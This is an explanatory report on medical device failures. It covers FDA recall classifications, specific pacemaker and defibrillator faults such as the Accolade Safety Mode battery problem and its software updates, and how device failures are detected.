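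The most common problems were seldom the most dangerous. Only about 1% of recalls for calculation and output errors were in Class I, compared with 12% of those in which treatment failed or stopped. This fits the suspicion that a sample of harmless failures, like Wallace and Kuhn's, has too few faults that act directly on the patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues did include the worst cases. For example, one patient's death had been reported in connection with the X-ray lockups, although the FDA had put that recall in Class II.

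### Why software's share falls from 64% to 19%

Software caused 64.3% of the computer-related recalls, but those recalls covered only 19.2% of the 12 million devices affected. That averages about 3,000 devices per software recall and 22,500 for each of the other recalls.

Alemzadeh and colleagues did not explain the difference, but their figures for the most hazardous recalls suggest a reason:

| Device | Recalls | Devices | Devices per recall |
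|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accelerator (radiotherapy) | 13 | 4,415 | 340 |
| Image processing system | 15 | 15,069 | 1,005 |
| External defibrillator | 17 | 415,537 | 24,443 |
| Infusion pump | 15 | 945,300 | 63,020 |

Radiology machines run complicated software and are often recalled for software faults, but hospitals own few of them. A hospital may have one or two linear accelerators and hundreds of infusion pumps. Batteries and circuit boards fail in cheap devices that manufacturers sell by the hundred thousand.

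In Maisel's study, by contrast, software accounted for a larger share of devices than of advisories. The two results are compatible because Maisel compared similar products, whereas across all medical devices, the size of a recall depends more on how many units of the product exist. Alemzadeh and colleagues' data include two hazardous software recalls of ICDs, which covered 170,542 devices, an average of about 85,000 each.

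Software's share also depends on how serious the recalls are. Software caused 14 of the 42 computer-related recalls in Class I, or a third. People easily mistake such shares of recalls for shares of failures. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which draws on the same work, calls software the leading cause of medical device failures, but the 2013 study found only that software was the leading cause of computer-related recalls.

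Manufacturers also dealt with software and hardware faults differently. They fixed 80% of the software faults with a new version or a patch, and for most of the others they sent only a warning or instructions. For hardware faults, they usually had to repair or replace the device. But they handled eight of the 179 hardware recalls with a software update, so a software update does not always mean the fault was in the software.

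### Newer classifications

Nobody seems to have repeated Wallace and Kuhn's work using recent recalls. Newer studies mostly use the cause that the FDA picks for each recall from a list of about 40.

The largest is by Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. They searched 43,100 recalls for the word "software" and found it in 9,639. Only 3,715 of these had one of the FDA's six software causes:

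| FDA's cause | Recalls | Share of the 3,715 |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 3,103 | 84% |
| Software design change | 157 | 4% |
| Software change control | 126 | 3% |
| Software design manufacturing process | 125 | 3% |
| Software manufacturing or deployment | 111 | 3% |
| Software in the use environment | 93 | 3% |

The "software design" category is too broad to be very informative, since it could include a wrong constant, a missing function or a misjudged interaction. The two causes that concern changes add up to about 8%, close to Wallace and Kuhn's 6% for change impact, but the definitions differ too much for the similarity to mean much. Chen and colleagues also looked only at devices that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for products similar to existing ones. The study therefore leaves out pacemakers and ICDs, which go through a stricter process.

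Even software's share of recalls depends on how researchers group the causes. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026), which trained a language model to predict the causes of recalls, sorted the FDA's labels into nine categories and put software design under "Design", not "Software". If Chen and colleagues had also put it there, software's share of all 43,100 recalls would have fallen from 9% to 1.4%.

Estimates of the share of recalls caused by software also vary widely for AI-enabled medical devices, most of which are used in radiology. Chen and colleagues attributed 46% of the recalls they studied to software. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) put the figure at 75%. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used codes from adverse event reports and safety notices.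 They found software problems for only 11 of the 43 recalled devices (26%), and problems with how people used the devices for 12. The three studies cover slightly different sets of devices, and Ren and colleagues counted devices rather than recalls, but much of the spread must come from differences in what each team called a software problem.

One reason for the confusion is that manufacturers explain each recall in free text, without standard categories. *Classification of System and Software Related FDA Medical Device Recalls* (2024) proposed a three-level scheme and tried it on defibrillators. Wallace and Kuhn had concluded in 1999 that it is difficult to fit descriptions into a classification their writers had not used. An engineer who has just found the fault can classify it far more reliably than a researcher reading a two-sentence description years later.

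### A sensing threshold that got stuck

Recent letters from manufacturers describe some faults in enough detail to trace each step. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) concerns the Aurora EV-ICD, a defibrillator whose lead lies under the breastbone rather than inside the heart.

The device recognises a heartbeat when the electrical signal rises above a threshold. Each time it senses a beat, it spends about 129 milliseconds measuring the height of the spike, and then lowers the threshold in stages:

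1. For the first 360 milliseconds, the threshold is 53% of the spike's height, so that the device does not count the same beat twice.
2. For up to another 1,500 milliseconds, it is usually 25%, which is still high enough to ignore signals from the atria and from other muscles.
3. After that, it drops to a level set by the doctor, low enough to detect the weak signals of ventricular fibrillation.

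The fault appeared when the device was preparing a shock. If its capacitors finished charging during the 129-millisecond measurement, this interrupted the measurement, and the threshold stuck at 53% until a spike rose above it. If the heart's signal had become much weaker in the meantime, the device could not sense the beats it needed to time the shock, which delayed the shock. Committed shocks were not affected.

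Medtronic called this a rare sequence of events, but the first step was probably not rare. At 200 beats a minute, beats are 300 milliseconds apart, so a charge ending at a random moment would have a 43% chance of interrupting a measurement. The unusual part must have been the sudden weakening of the signal.

By October 2025, Medtronic knew of six delays of 2 to 17 seconds among about 4,900 implanted devices. Five had happened while doctors were testing whether the device could stop a dangerous rhythm. None had caused permanent harm. The company advised against replacing the devices and asked clinics to install new software within three to six months. The FDA classified the recall as Class II, according to ItsRecalled's *Medtronic, Inc. recalls Aurora EV-ICD and Clinical EV-ICD*.

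This fault needed only two conditions beyond an ordinary shock, as Wallace and Kuhn count them. One was a coincidence of timing, and the other was a change in the patient's heart signal. Neither is a programmable setting, so testers could have tried every pair of settings and still missed the fault.

### A safety feature that weakened the shock

Medtronic's Cobalt and Crome defibrillators have a feature called Short Circuit Protection. As Sachdev, Shanker and colleagues (2022) explained for the Heart Rhythm Society, it stops a shock if the device detects unexpected current, and Medtronic originally designed it for damaged leads. In a normal shock, the current flows first one way and then the other. In some devices, a small stray current during the second phase set off the protection, so the patient received only the first phase, with about 79% of the intended energy (32 joules instead of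 40).

Medtronic's *Potential for Intermittent-Reduced-Energy Shock Due To Short Circuit Protection Event* (2022) gives two failure rates that show why exposure matters. By June 2022, the company had identified 27 affected devices, or 0.03% of those distributed. But this fault can show up only when a device gives a shock, and most had never given one. Among patients who had received a shock, the rate was 0.77%, about 25 times higher. Medtronic projected that this rate would reach about 5% after two years without a repair.

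Medtronic, the manufacturer, estimated that the fault carried a 0.002% risk of death over two years, compared with at least 0.032% from complications of replacing the device, and it advised against replacement. The FDA still put the recall in Class I. New software became available in August 2022. By March 2024 the number of affected devices had risen to 136, none of which had both the new software and the recommended shock settings.

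This fault is hard to classify as hardware or software. The stray current was in the circuitry, but the device's response to it weakened the shock, and new software was enough to stop that. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers, in which weak batteries triggered Safety Mode, are hard to classify for the same reason. In 2023, Medtronic recalled 348,616 defibrillators in the United States because of another problem with the same protection feature. According to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, the feature could activate wrongly in devices with a certain type of feedthrough (the part that carries wires through the sealed case), and they might deliver little or no energy. The FDA's record of that recall lists the cause as still under investigation by the company, so a study that relied on the FDA's labels would not count it as either hardware or software.

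### An Abort button that stopped the wrong thing

Software faults outside the implant can also endanger patients. To test a defibrillator, a doctor may use an external programmer to deliberately start a dangerous rhythm and then let the device treat it. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records, lists a June 2025 recall of 22,091 Medtronic programmers. Their Abort button stopped the selected test but left only a limited time to cancel the high-voltage treatment that followed. The code may have worked as its designers intended. If so, the mistake was in the requirements, because a doctor who presses Abort during such a test would reasonably expect it to stop the shock as well.

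In December 2024, the Heart Rhythm Society passed on Abbott's warning about a software anomaly, also in a programmer, that could occur in very specific circumstances while doctors were completing the setup of the company's AVEIR DR leadless pacemaker. Neither problem would appear in the manufacturers' tables of confirmed malfunctions, because a laboratory examining the implants would find nothing wrong with them.

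## What happened when a pacemaker's backup mode and its software repair both misbehaved?

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a backup mode, Safety Mode, which should keep the heart beating if a critical part of the device fails. In December 2024, the company warned doctors that a weak battery could force some of these pacemakers into Safety Mode permanently, and that the mode could stop pacing some of the patients who needed it most. A software update in August 2025 greatly reduced the risk but had faults. A second update, in March 2026, corrected those faults but left other problems.

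### From a weak battery to Safety Mode

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) describes how a pacemaker ends up in Safety Mode:

1. Because of variation in how the batteries were assembled, lithium salts build up in some of them. This can leave too little electrolyte between the electrodes, so the battery's internal resistance rises with age.
2. The pacemaker uses more power for wireless communication than for anything else. When it communicates with a programmer or a monitor in the patient's home, a battery with high resistance cannot keep its voltage up.
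3. If the voltage drops below a minimum, the device resets, which also interrupts the communication.
4. The next session may cause another reset. After three resets within 48 hours, the firmware switches the pacemaker to Safety Mode.

Wireless communication was involved in every confirmed case that the company traced to battery resistance. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), doctors can find out that a pacemaker is in Safety Mode only through an office visit or remote monitoring. Checking a vulnerable device could therefore trigger Safety Mode.

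Each rule in the firmware makes sense by itself. A reset is a reasonable response to a sudden loss of voltage, and repeated resets could mean that the device's electronics are failing. But these batteries could still power ordinary pacing, just not the radio at the same time. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, the switch to Safety Mode is irreversible and the mode uses more power than normal operation, so the firmware made a weak battery drain faster.

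### What the fixed settings do to patients

Nobody can adjust Safety Mode to the patient. Boston Scientific lists its settings, and most of them can cause trouble:

| Setting | In Safety Mode | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers | Senses and paces only the ventricles | The atria and ventricles get out of step, which can worsen heart failure |
| Sensitivity | Reacts to signals as small as 0.25 millivolts | The device counts muscle signals as heartbeats |
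| Wiring | Unipolar: the circuit runs from the lead to the pacemaker's case | The device picks up signals from the chest muscles near the case |
| Strength of pulse | 5 volts for 1 millisecond | Chest muscles or the diaphragm twitch, and the battery runs down sooner |
| Magnet response | Off | Doctors can't use a magnet to make the device pace without sensing |

Safety Mode's sensitivity and wiring are its most dangerous combination because they can make it mistake a tensed chest muscle for a heartbeat. The mode paces at 72.5 beats a minute but withholds a pulse each time it makes this mistake. It has a rule that makes it pace without sensing when there is electrical noise, but the reported pauses show that this rule does not always help. During a pause, a patient whose heart has no adequate rhythm of its own may faint within seconds. According to Boston Scientific, doctors can't reliably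 identify these patients in advance by asking them to tense their muscles.

These settings were presumably chosen to work in as many emergencies as possible. A strong pulse is more likely to make the heart contract, and unipolar wiring can still work if one of a lead's two conductors breaks. But high sensitivity is a poor choice for a patient who depends on every pulse.

Boston Scientific's notice cites a study by Caughron, Dhruva and Raitt, *Complications Associated With Safety Mode Initiation in Recalled Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2025), which covered 121 medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Among patients who were already vulnerable to Safety Mode's settings and whose pacemakers entered it, 52% had a major complication, such as fainting or nearly fainting, a fall with an injury, a pause in the heartbeat, or death. This figure does not apply to everyone with one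 of these pacemakers.

Other manufacturers' backup modes seem to cause less harm. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2025) reports 574 major events in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2021 to 2024 that involved the backup modes of four manufacturers. Safety Mode accounted for 525 of them, Abbott's mode for 31, Medtronic's for 18 and Biotronik's for none.

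Those totals don't show how dangerous each mode is, because the battery problem put many more devices into Safety Mode and the recalls encouraged doctors to report them. The fainting cases are more informative. In 204 of the 349 fainting cases linked to Safety Mode (58%), the report described the pacemaker withholding pulses. No report about Abbott's or Medtronic's modes described this. A conference abstract of the same title by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) counted 71 fainting cases for those two modes between 2014 and 2024. If pulses had been withheld as often as in Safety Mode, about 41 of those 71 reports should have mentioned it. People who knew about the recalls may have looked harder for withheld pulses in Boston Scientific's devices, but that is unlikely to explain why the count was zero instead of about 41.

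The death counts are less reliable. The journal article found 13 deaths in four years, while the abstract found 6 in eleven years. The article covers one more manufacturer, but the two versions probably also used different rules for including reports.

Backup modes can be hazardous in defibrillators too. According to *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, a failed firmware update can leave some Abbott models in a backup mode that turns off shocks, so the device cannot treat a dangerous fast rhythm. Accolade pacemakers also have a separate safety switch that changes the wiring to unipolar when a lead problem is suspected. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* cites case reports of Boston Scientific devices, used with other companies' leads, in which false lead alarms came with electrical noise and suppressed pacing.

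### The earlier warning from Ingenio pacemakers

Another Boston Scientific family had this problem before Accolade. In June 2021, the company warned that battery resistance could rise with age in some of its Ingenio pacemakers and related models, and put them into Safety Mode. The recall covered 48,000 devices, according to BioWorld's *Boston Scientific recalls Ingenio devices due to faulty transition to safety mode*. There had been 65 such cases, and three patients had needed external pacing.

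That is 0.14% of the devices. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) gave much higher rates for devices that had been in use for a long time:

| Years since implantation | Devices that had entered Safety Mode |
|---|---|
| 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 11 | 49% |

If these are cumulative rates, a pacemaker that had reached its tenth year without entering Safety Mode had a 42% chance of entering it during the next year (37 of the remaining 88 percentage points). The figure for year 11 may be rather uncertain, since few pacemakers stay in use that long.

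By then, Boston Scientific also knew of 15 pauses in pacing, some lasting about 20 seconds, while a device was communicating with a programmer or home monitor. Three patients who depended on their pacemakers had died. Those deaths might not have happened if doctors had replaced the devices when the company recommended. For at-risk patients, that was when the battery had three or four years left, depending on the model. The company estimated that devices left in past that point carried a 1 in 769 risk of life-threatening harm by 11 years.

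### The recall of December 2024

Boston Scientific wrote to doctors about the Accolade family on 12 December 2024, three and a half years after the first Ingenio warning. A company spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the recall covered about 203,000 pacemakers built before September 2018. The FDA put the recall in Class I the following February and listed 832 injuries and two deaths.

At that point, there was no software repair. The company advised doctors to replace any pacemaker that entered Safety Mode, and to do so immediately if the patient was at high risk. For at-risk patients with certain models, it recommended replacement once the battery had four years or less left, even if nothing had gone wrong. Neither the company nor the FDA recommended replacing every affected device as a precaution.

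The FDA said it was still evaluating the risk in all Accolade pacemakers, not just those in the recall. The wider evaluation proved important because newer devices could develop the problem too.

### Crude rates and lifetime rates

In its September 2025 notice, Boston Scientific reported 1,360 cases of Safety Mode caused by high battery resistance among 1,839,400 Accolade pacemakers distributed worldwide. That is a crude rate of 0.07%, or about one device in 1,350, but the company's lifetime rate for one group is 3.27%, or one in 31.

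Both figures can be right because the fault takes years to appear. Suppose it appears only in the ninth year, and only 100 of 1,000 pacemakers have reached that age. If three of those 100 enter Safety Mode, the crude rate is 0.3%, but the rate among devices old enough to show the fault is 3%. The other 900 are too new to count as evidence of reliability.

The table gives the company's figures and crude rates calculated from them. CRT pacemakers, which coordinate the two ventricles, use the same long-life battery as some of the dual-chamber models.

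| Group | Type | Devices distributed | Safety Mode cases | Crude rate | Lifetime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 recall | CRT | 21,300 | 281 | 1.32% | 3.27% |
| December 2024 recall | Dual-chamber, long-life battery | 58,600 | 183 | 0.31% | 3.27% (projected) |
| December 2024 recall | Dual-chamber, standard battery | 123,400 | 605 | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| All others | CRT | 124,100 | 83 | 0.07% | 1.16% |
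| All others | Dual-chamber, long-life battery | 534,200 | 23 | 0.004% | 1.16% (projected) |
| All others | Dual-chamber, standard battery | 683,000 | 125 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| All others | Single-chamber | 294,900 | 60 | 0.02% | 0.19% |

The devices in the 2024 recall made up 11% of the total but 79% of the cases. Their age explains part of this, but not all of it, because their lifetime rates are also higher.

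The gap between crude and lifetime rates is largest for the newer dual-chamber pacemakers with the long-life battery. Only 23 of 534,200 had entered Safety Mode, but Boston Scientific projected a lifetime rate of 1.16%, about 270 times the crude rate. The company took the projected rate from CRT pacemakers rather than from those 23 cases, because CRT pacemakers drain the same battery faster and so reach the dangerous stage sooner. This is a sensible way to estimate a failure rate before the failures happen, but it assumes that the battery ages the same way in both types of device.

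About 1.37 million of these pacemakers were still in use. If each group's lifetime rate applied to all of its active devices and none were updated, about 9,200 would enter Safety Mode, nearly seven times as many as had by September 2025. That estimate is probably too high, because many patients will die of other causes before their batteries reach that stage.

### The first update and its faults

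Boston Scientific released its first software repair, Brady SMR5, in August 2025. It keeps pacemakers out of Safety Mode but does not make the mode itself safer. Once a day, the pacemaker sends a few milliseconds of radio signal and measures how the battery responds. If the battery's resistance is elevated, the pacemaker issues an alert, and the clinic contacts the company to work out when to replace the device. If the resistance continues to rise, the firmware turns off wireless communication before it can cause repeated resets. The clinic can then communicate with the pacemaker only by holding a wand over the patient's chest. Ten years of daily tests use about one day of battery life.

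The FDA also treated this update as a correction in its most serious class. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*, the new recalls highlighted the urgency of installing the update.

By September, Boston Scientific had found two unintended behaviours in the new software. It later found a third through an internal investigation:

| What the update did wrong | Consequence |
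|---|---|
| It left brief automatic radio wake-ups on when it should have turned off all wireless communication | The wake-ups could still put the pacemaker into Safety Mode, although less often than full sessions |
| It misread the daily battery test if a magnet was nearby | It turned off wireless communication, and therefore remote monitoring, in pacemakers that did not need it |
| Its measurement of battery status could freeze | The clinic could see out-of-date information about the battery |

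The magnet fault could also produce a false alert that the pacemaker had been due for replacement since 1 January 2000. The FDA knew of no cases of the frozen battery status in patients. Australia's regulator, the TGA, said the status would stay frozen until a clinic next checked the device with a programmer.

None of these faults changed how the pacemakers sensed or paced the heart, and Boston Scientific continued to strongly recommend the update. That was reasonable, because a vulnerable patient without the update might stop receiving pulses, which is more serious than the unnecessary loss of remote monitoring that the update might cause.

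### The second update and what it left

The second update, Brady SMR6, corrected all three faults in March 2026, but installing it did not always restore remote monitoring. Some patients who had lost remote monitoring because of a magnet also needed a new home communicator, according to a letter from Boston Scientific to their doctors.

Boston Scientific had meanwhile analysed more than 123,000 US pacemakers with the first update, for up to three months each. In its March 2026 letter, the company estimated that 7.6% of CRT pacemakers and dual-chamber models with the long-life battery would need early replacement because the software would turn off wireless communication. It therefore extended the recall to all of these devices, whatever their age.

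This 7.6% is more than twice the highest lifetime rate of Safety Mode (3.27%), and more than six times the rate for newer devices with the same battery (1.16%). The figures come from different analyses, and three months is a short basis for a lifetime estimate. Even so, they suggest that the software would lead doctors to replace many pacemakers that would never have entered Safety Mode. The FDA also said the first-stage alert might be oversensitive, and pointed clinics to customised advice from the company to limit premature replacements. The battery test has the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as a defibrillator's detection settings.

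Boston Scientific expects an affected device to lose 10.9% of its life on average, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. At the average loss, a pacemaker that would otherwise last ten years would have to be surgically replaced about 13 months early. The loss is only about 1% when averaged over all the long-life devices, but that figure understates the effect on patients who need surgery sooner.

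The second update left some other problems too:

- Communication through the wand can still put some pacemakers into Safety Mode during a clinic visit. This risk applies to patients who depend on pacing, are not on remote monitoring, and have a long-life battery with three years or less left.
- If the software turns off wireless communication in a remotely monitored device, the clinic no longer receives the alert that the first update generated. Instead, the patient appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" page after 14 days.
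- The battery test needs further refinement, and Boston Scientific said it was developing another update.

By 18 March 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. The most common outcome of Safety Mode is early replacement of the device, so many of the injuries were probably replacement surgeries rather than faints or falls. Others may have been replacements prompted by the new alerts. The number of injuries was about three times the 832 in the original recall notice, but more reporting and a wider recall could account for part of the increase.

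The FDA page on the case refers readers to the March correction for current advice. The page's latest update, on 12 June 2026, only added a timeline, and there appears to be no later Accolade notice.

### Update or operate?

Replacing a pacemaker removes the faulty battery and the risk from the update, but surgery has its own risks. The best direct evidence on replacing recalled devices comes from defibrillators. *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006) surveyed 17 Canadian centres that had 2,915 patients with recalled devices. Doctors had replaced 533 of the devices and followed those patients for an average of 2.7 months.

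| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication after replacement | 43 of 533 | 8.1% |
| Complication that required another operation | 31 of 533 | 5.8% |
| Death after removal of an infected device | 2 of 533 | 0.4% |
| Malfunction related to the recall | 3 of 2,915 | 0.1% |

None of the three malfunctions harmed a patient. More might have appeared if all the devices had stayed implanted for years, but the malfunctions would have had to become far more common and more harmful to justify the surgery.

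In 2017, the FDA published failure rates for a firmware update meant to fix security flaws in Abbott's pacemakers. The flaws could have let a nearby attacker change a pacemaker's settings or run down its battery, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that 465,000 US patients had affected devices, that no one was known to have been harmed by the flaws, and that the update took about three minutes at a clinic.

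The rates, as given in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, came from earlier updates by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. The last column shows what they would mean if all 465,000 patients had the update:

| Problem during an update | Rate | Expected cases in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads because the update was incomplete | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
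| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The risk of needing another operation in the Canadian study was about 1,900 times the risk of losing all pacemaker function during a firmware update. But for a patient who depends on pacing, a complete loss of function can be much worse than a second operation. CISA therefore passed on advice that doctors consider updating these patients' pacemakers in a place where they can provide temporary pacing and replace the device immediately.

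These rates allow a rough comparison for the 1.37 million Accolade pacemakers in use. Updating all of them would disable about 41 if the St. Jude rate applied. Replacing all of them would lead to about 79,000 further operations at the Canadian rate. Doing neither would put up to about 9,200 into Safety Mode. The surgical estimate is particularly uncertain because it uses results from defibrillators in 2004 and 2005, but replacing every device would make sense only if that estimate were many times too high.

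The choice was harder for at-risk patients before the first update existed. For someone with a CRT pacemaker in the 2024 recall, multiplying the 3.27% lifetime rate by the 52% complication rate gives a risk of about 1.7%. That is lower than the 5.8% risk of a second operation after replacement, but the less likely outcome can be a cardiac arrest at home, which is worse than a usually treatable problem after surgery. Most of these patients would need a new pacemaker within about four years anyway, so early replacement mainly brought forward a risk they already faced. The company's advice to replace devices early was therefore defensible for this group, though it would have been harmful if applied to everyone.

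Waiting until a device enters Safety Mode makes the operation to remove it more dangerous. Electric surgical tools produce signals that the pacemaker can mistake for heartbeats. Because the circuit runs through the case, pacing also stops when the surgeon lifts the device out of the chest.

St. Jude's failure rates don't cover the risk that new software installs correctly but is itself faulty. All three faults in the first Accolade update were of this kind. An installation failure usually happens in a clinic, where someone can respond, but a fault in new firmware may not show up until weeks later, when the patient is at home.

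## How are failures found, and how long does it take?

When a pacemaker or defibrillator fails outside a clinic, people find out only if the patient feels something, the device sends an alert, or somebody examines the device later. Fornell (2019) described three failures from a single fault in Medtronic pacemakers. One patient, who depended on the device, died. Another felt dizzy, and the clinic found that it could not communicate with the pacemaker. In the third case, the doctor could not connect to the pacemaker before implanting it, so the failure harmed nobody.

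Each way of finding failures has its own blind spots:

| Route | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Faults that appear quickly, under conditions the testers try | Rare faults and those that take years to develop |
| Clinic check | Weak batteries, damaged leads, stored heart rhythms | Sudden failures between visits |
| Remote monitoring | Much of the same data, without a visit | Anything the device does not measure or the software does not pass on |
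| Symptoms | A pacemaker that stops pacing a patient who needs it | A defibrillator that cannot give a shock, until the patient needs one |
| Laboratory analysis | Why a returned device failed | Devices that nobody returns |
| Examination after death | Fatal failures that looked like heart disease | Failures in the many devices that nobody checks |
| Doctors comparing cases | A pattern across several patients | Faults too rare to show up twice in one clinic |

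### Testing before sale

Many heart devices go on sale without a test in patients. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* (2024) examined 137 recalls in the FDA's most serious class, which involved 157 devices. Manufacturers had tested only 30 of these (19.1%) in patients before sale. The share depended heavily on how the device reached the market:

| Route to market | Recalled devices | Tested in patients before sale |
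|---|---|---|
| 510(k), for devices similar to existing ones | 112 | 7 (6%) |
| Premarket approval, for high-risk devices | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Change to a device that already had premarket approval | 25 | 6 (24%) |

ICDs need premarket approval, but the last row suggests that manufacturers often change an approved device without a new clinical study. According to MedTech Dive, information about testing was unavailable for some devices, so the true share tested may be above 19.1%. The study also included only recalled devices, so it can't show whether testing makes a recall less likely.

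*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) started instead from the 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main clinical studies behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of only 6 to 9 months. Craven (2026) reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 71.7% of the recalls had causes that predated approval. Many of the faults were probably already in the devices during the trials but had not yet caused trouble. Both the share of devices recalled and the median time to recall are likely to grow, because the newest devices had been on sale for only 19 months when the study ended.

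A short trial can miss a fault that takes years to appear. In some Abbott pacemakers, for example, moisture could get in where the connector block meets the metal case. By June 2022, Abbott knew of 128 malfunctions among about 83,000 devices outside the US. According to *Approach to patients with Assurity® and Endurity® pacemakers*, the malfunctions appeared on average 2.1 years after implantation.

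Longer trials would still miss the rarest faults. The short circuit in Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillator affected about one device in 930, as far as Guidant knew. Even if a trial followed every patient long enough for the fault to appear, a trial of 500 patients would have only a 42% chance of including at least one failure. A 95% chance would require about 2,800 patients. In Harvard Health's *What you should know about recalls of cardiac devices*, a cardiologist, Dr. Kramer, says that virtually no amount of testing before sale would be enough to predict such rare events.

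Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices tend to come sooner. MedTech Dive reported that about 43% of these recalls happened within a year of authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the study behind that figure, suggests that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

### Clinic checks, symptoms and remote monitoring

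At a clinic check, staff use a device called a programmer to read the battery, the leads and any stored rhythms. How quickly they find a problem depends on when the patient next comes in. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* followed patients without remote monitoring whose pacemakers had switched their wiring after a suspected lead problem. The median time from implantation was 12.4 months to the switch and 19.3 months to a clinic first documenting a problem, a difference of about seven months.

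More frequent checks do not help with every fault. Medtronic told doctors in *Potential High Battery Impedance* (2015), a notice about its InSync III pacemakers, that neither extra visits nor new settings could reduce the risk, because nobody could predict which devices would fail. A check can also cause a failure. Carroll, writing for Reuters Health, reported that 8 of 158 InSync III battery failures happened while doctors were communicating with the device or programming it.

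Symptoms are a better warning for pacemakers than for defibrillators. A patient who depends on a pacemaker will soon feel it if the device stops, but a defibrillator that has lost the ability to give a shock can feel normal for years. Guidant's short circuit happened while the device was charging for a shock, so the first sign of trouble could come during a cardiac arrest.

Remote monitoring can reveal failures sooner, as with the battery alerts for Accolade pacemakers, but the monitoring software can also fail. Philips software sorts the electrical recordings from monitors that patients wear outside the body and sends suspicious ones to technicians, who decide whether to notify the patient's doctor. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the software did not route some recordings properly from July 2022 to July 2024, so no technician reviewed them. Some showed rhythms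 serious enough that the doctor should have heard about them, including ventricular tachycardia and pauses in the heartbeat. The FDA knew of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem.

The failure happened because one analysis step was turned off. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, all served by a single copy of the software. It also lists versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the step apparently stayed off through several releases. Philips called this a software configuration issue, but the FDA filed the cause as "Use error", so a search for software causes would miss this recall.

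The failure was hard to notice because most recordings still got through, and a doctor who received no alert had no reason to suspect that one was missing. The FDA's notice does not give the date when Philips discovered the problem. If it was in July 2024, when the affected period ended, detection took up to two years. Philips wrote to customers about five months later, on 18 December 2024, and the FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025). By then, the earliest events were 29 months old, and doctors had to log in to a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should process again. Philips put any newly found urgent events in a summary report instead of sending the usual urgent notification.

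### Examination after death

A fatal device failure can look just like the disease the device was implanted to treat. More than 90% of sudden cardiac deaths happen outside hospitals, according to UCSF's *Current Monitoring of Pacemakers, Defibrillators May Underestimate Device Problems* (2015), and medical examiners do not routinely check implanted devices.

To find out what they were missing, Zian Tseng and colleagues at UCSF, a university in San Francisco, investigated 517 sudden deaths in the city over 35 months. Of those who died, 22 had a pacemaker or defibrillator. The team performed full autopsies, read the devices' stored data, and found a concern about the device in half of the cases:

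| Concern | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Defibrillator failed to sense ventricular fibrillation properly | 5 |
| Hardware failure: one battery that drained rapidly and two broken leads | 3 |
| Defibrillator missed a fast rhythm because of its settings | 1 |
| Doctors had chosen an unsuitable type of device | 1 |
| Possible broken lead in a pacemaker-dependent patient with pneumonia | 1 |

Few of these would appear in the manufacturers' tables of confirmed generator malfunctions. The rapidly draining battery probably would, but lead problems would not, because leads are not part of the generator. A missed weak signal might not count as a malfunction either, because a defibrillator can miss one while working as its maker specified.

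People whose defibrillators work are less likely to die suddenly, so a study of sudden deaths will include an unusual number of devices that did not work. The 50% is therefore not a failure rate. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 72%, because there were only 22 cases. Tseng's team also identified all 712 San Francisco residents who had a defibrillator during the study, which gives a better denominator. Seven of the 11 device concerns were in this group. Over 35 months, these residents can have had at most about 2,080 device-years of use, so there were at least 3.4 deaths with a device concern per 1,000 device-years. That is about six times the recent rate of confirmed malfunctions in the better ICDs, though the two rates count different things and the first is based on only seven deaths.

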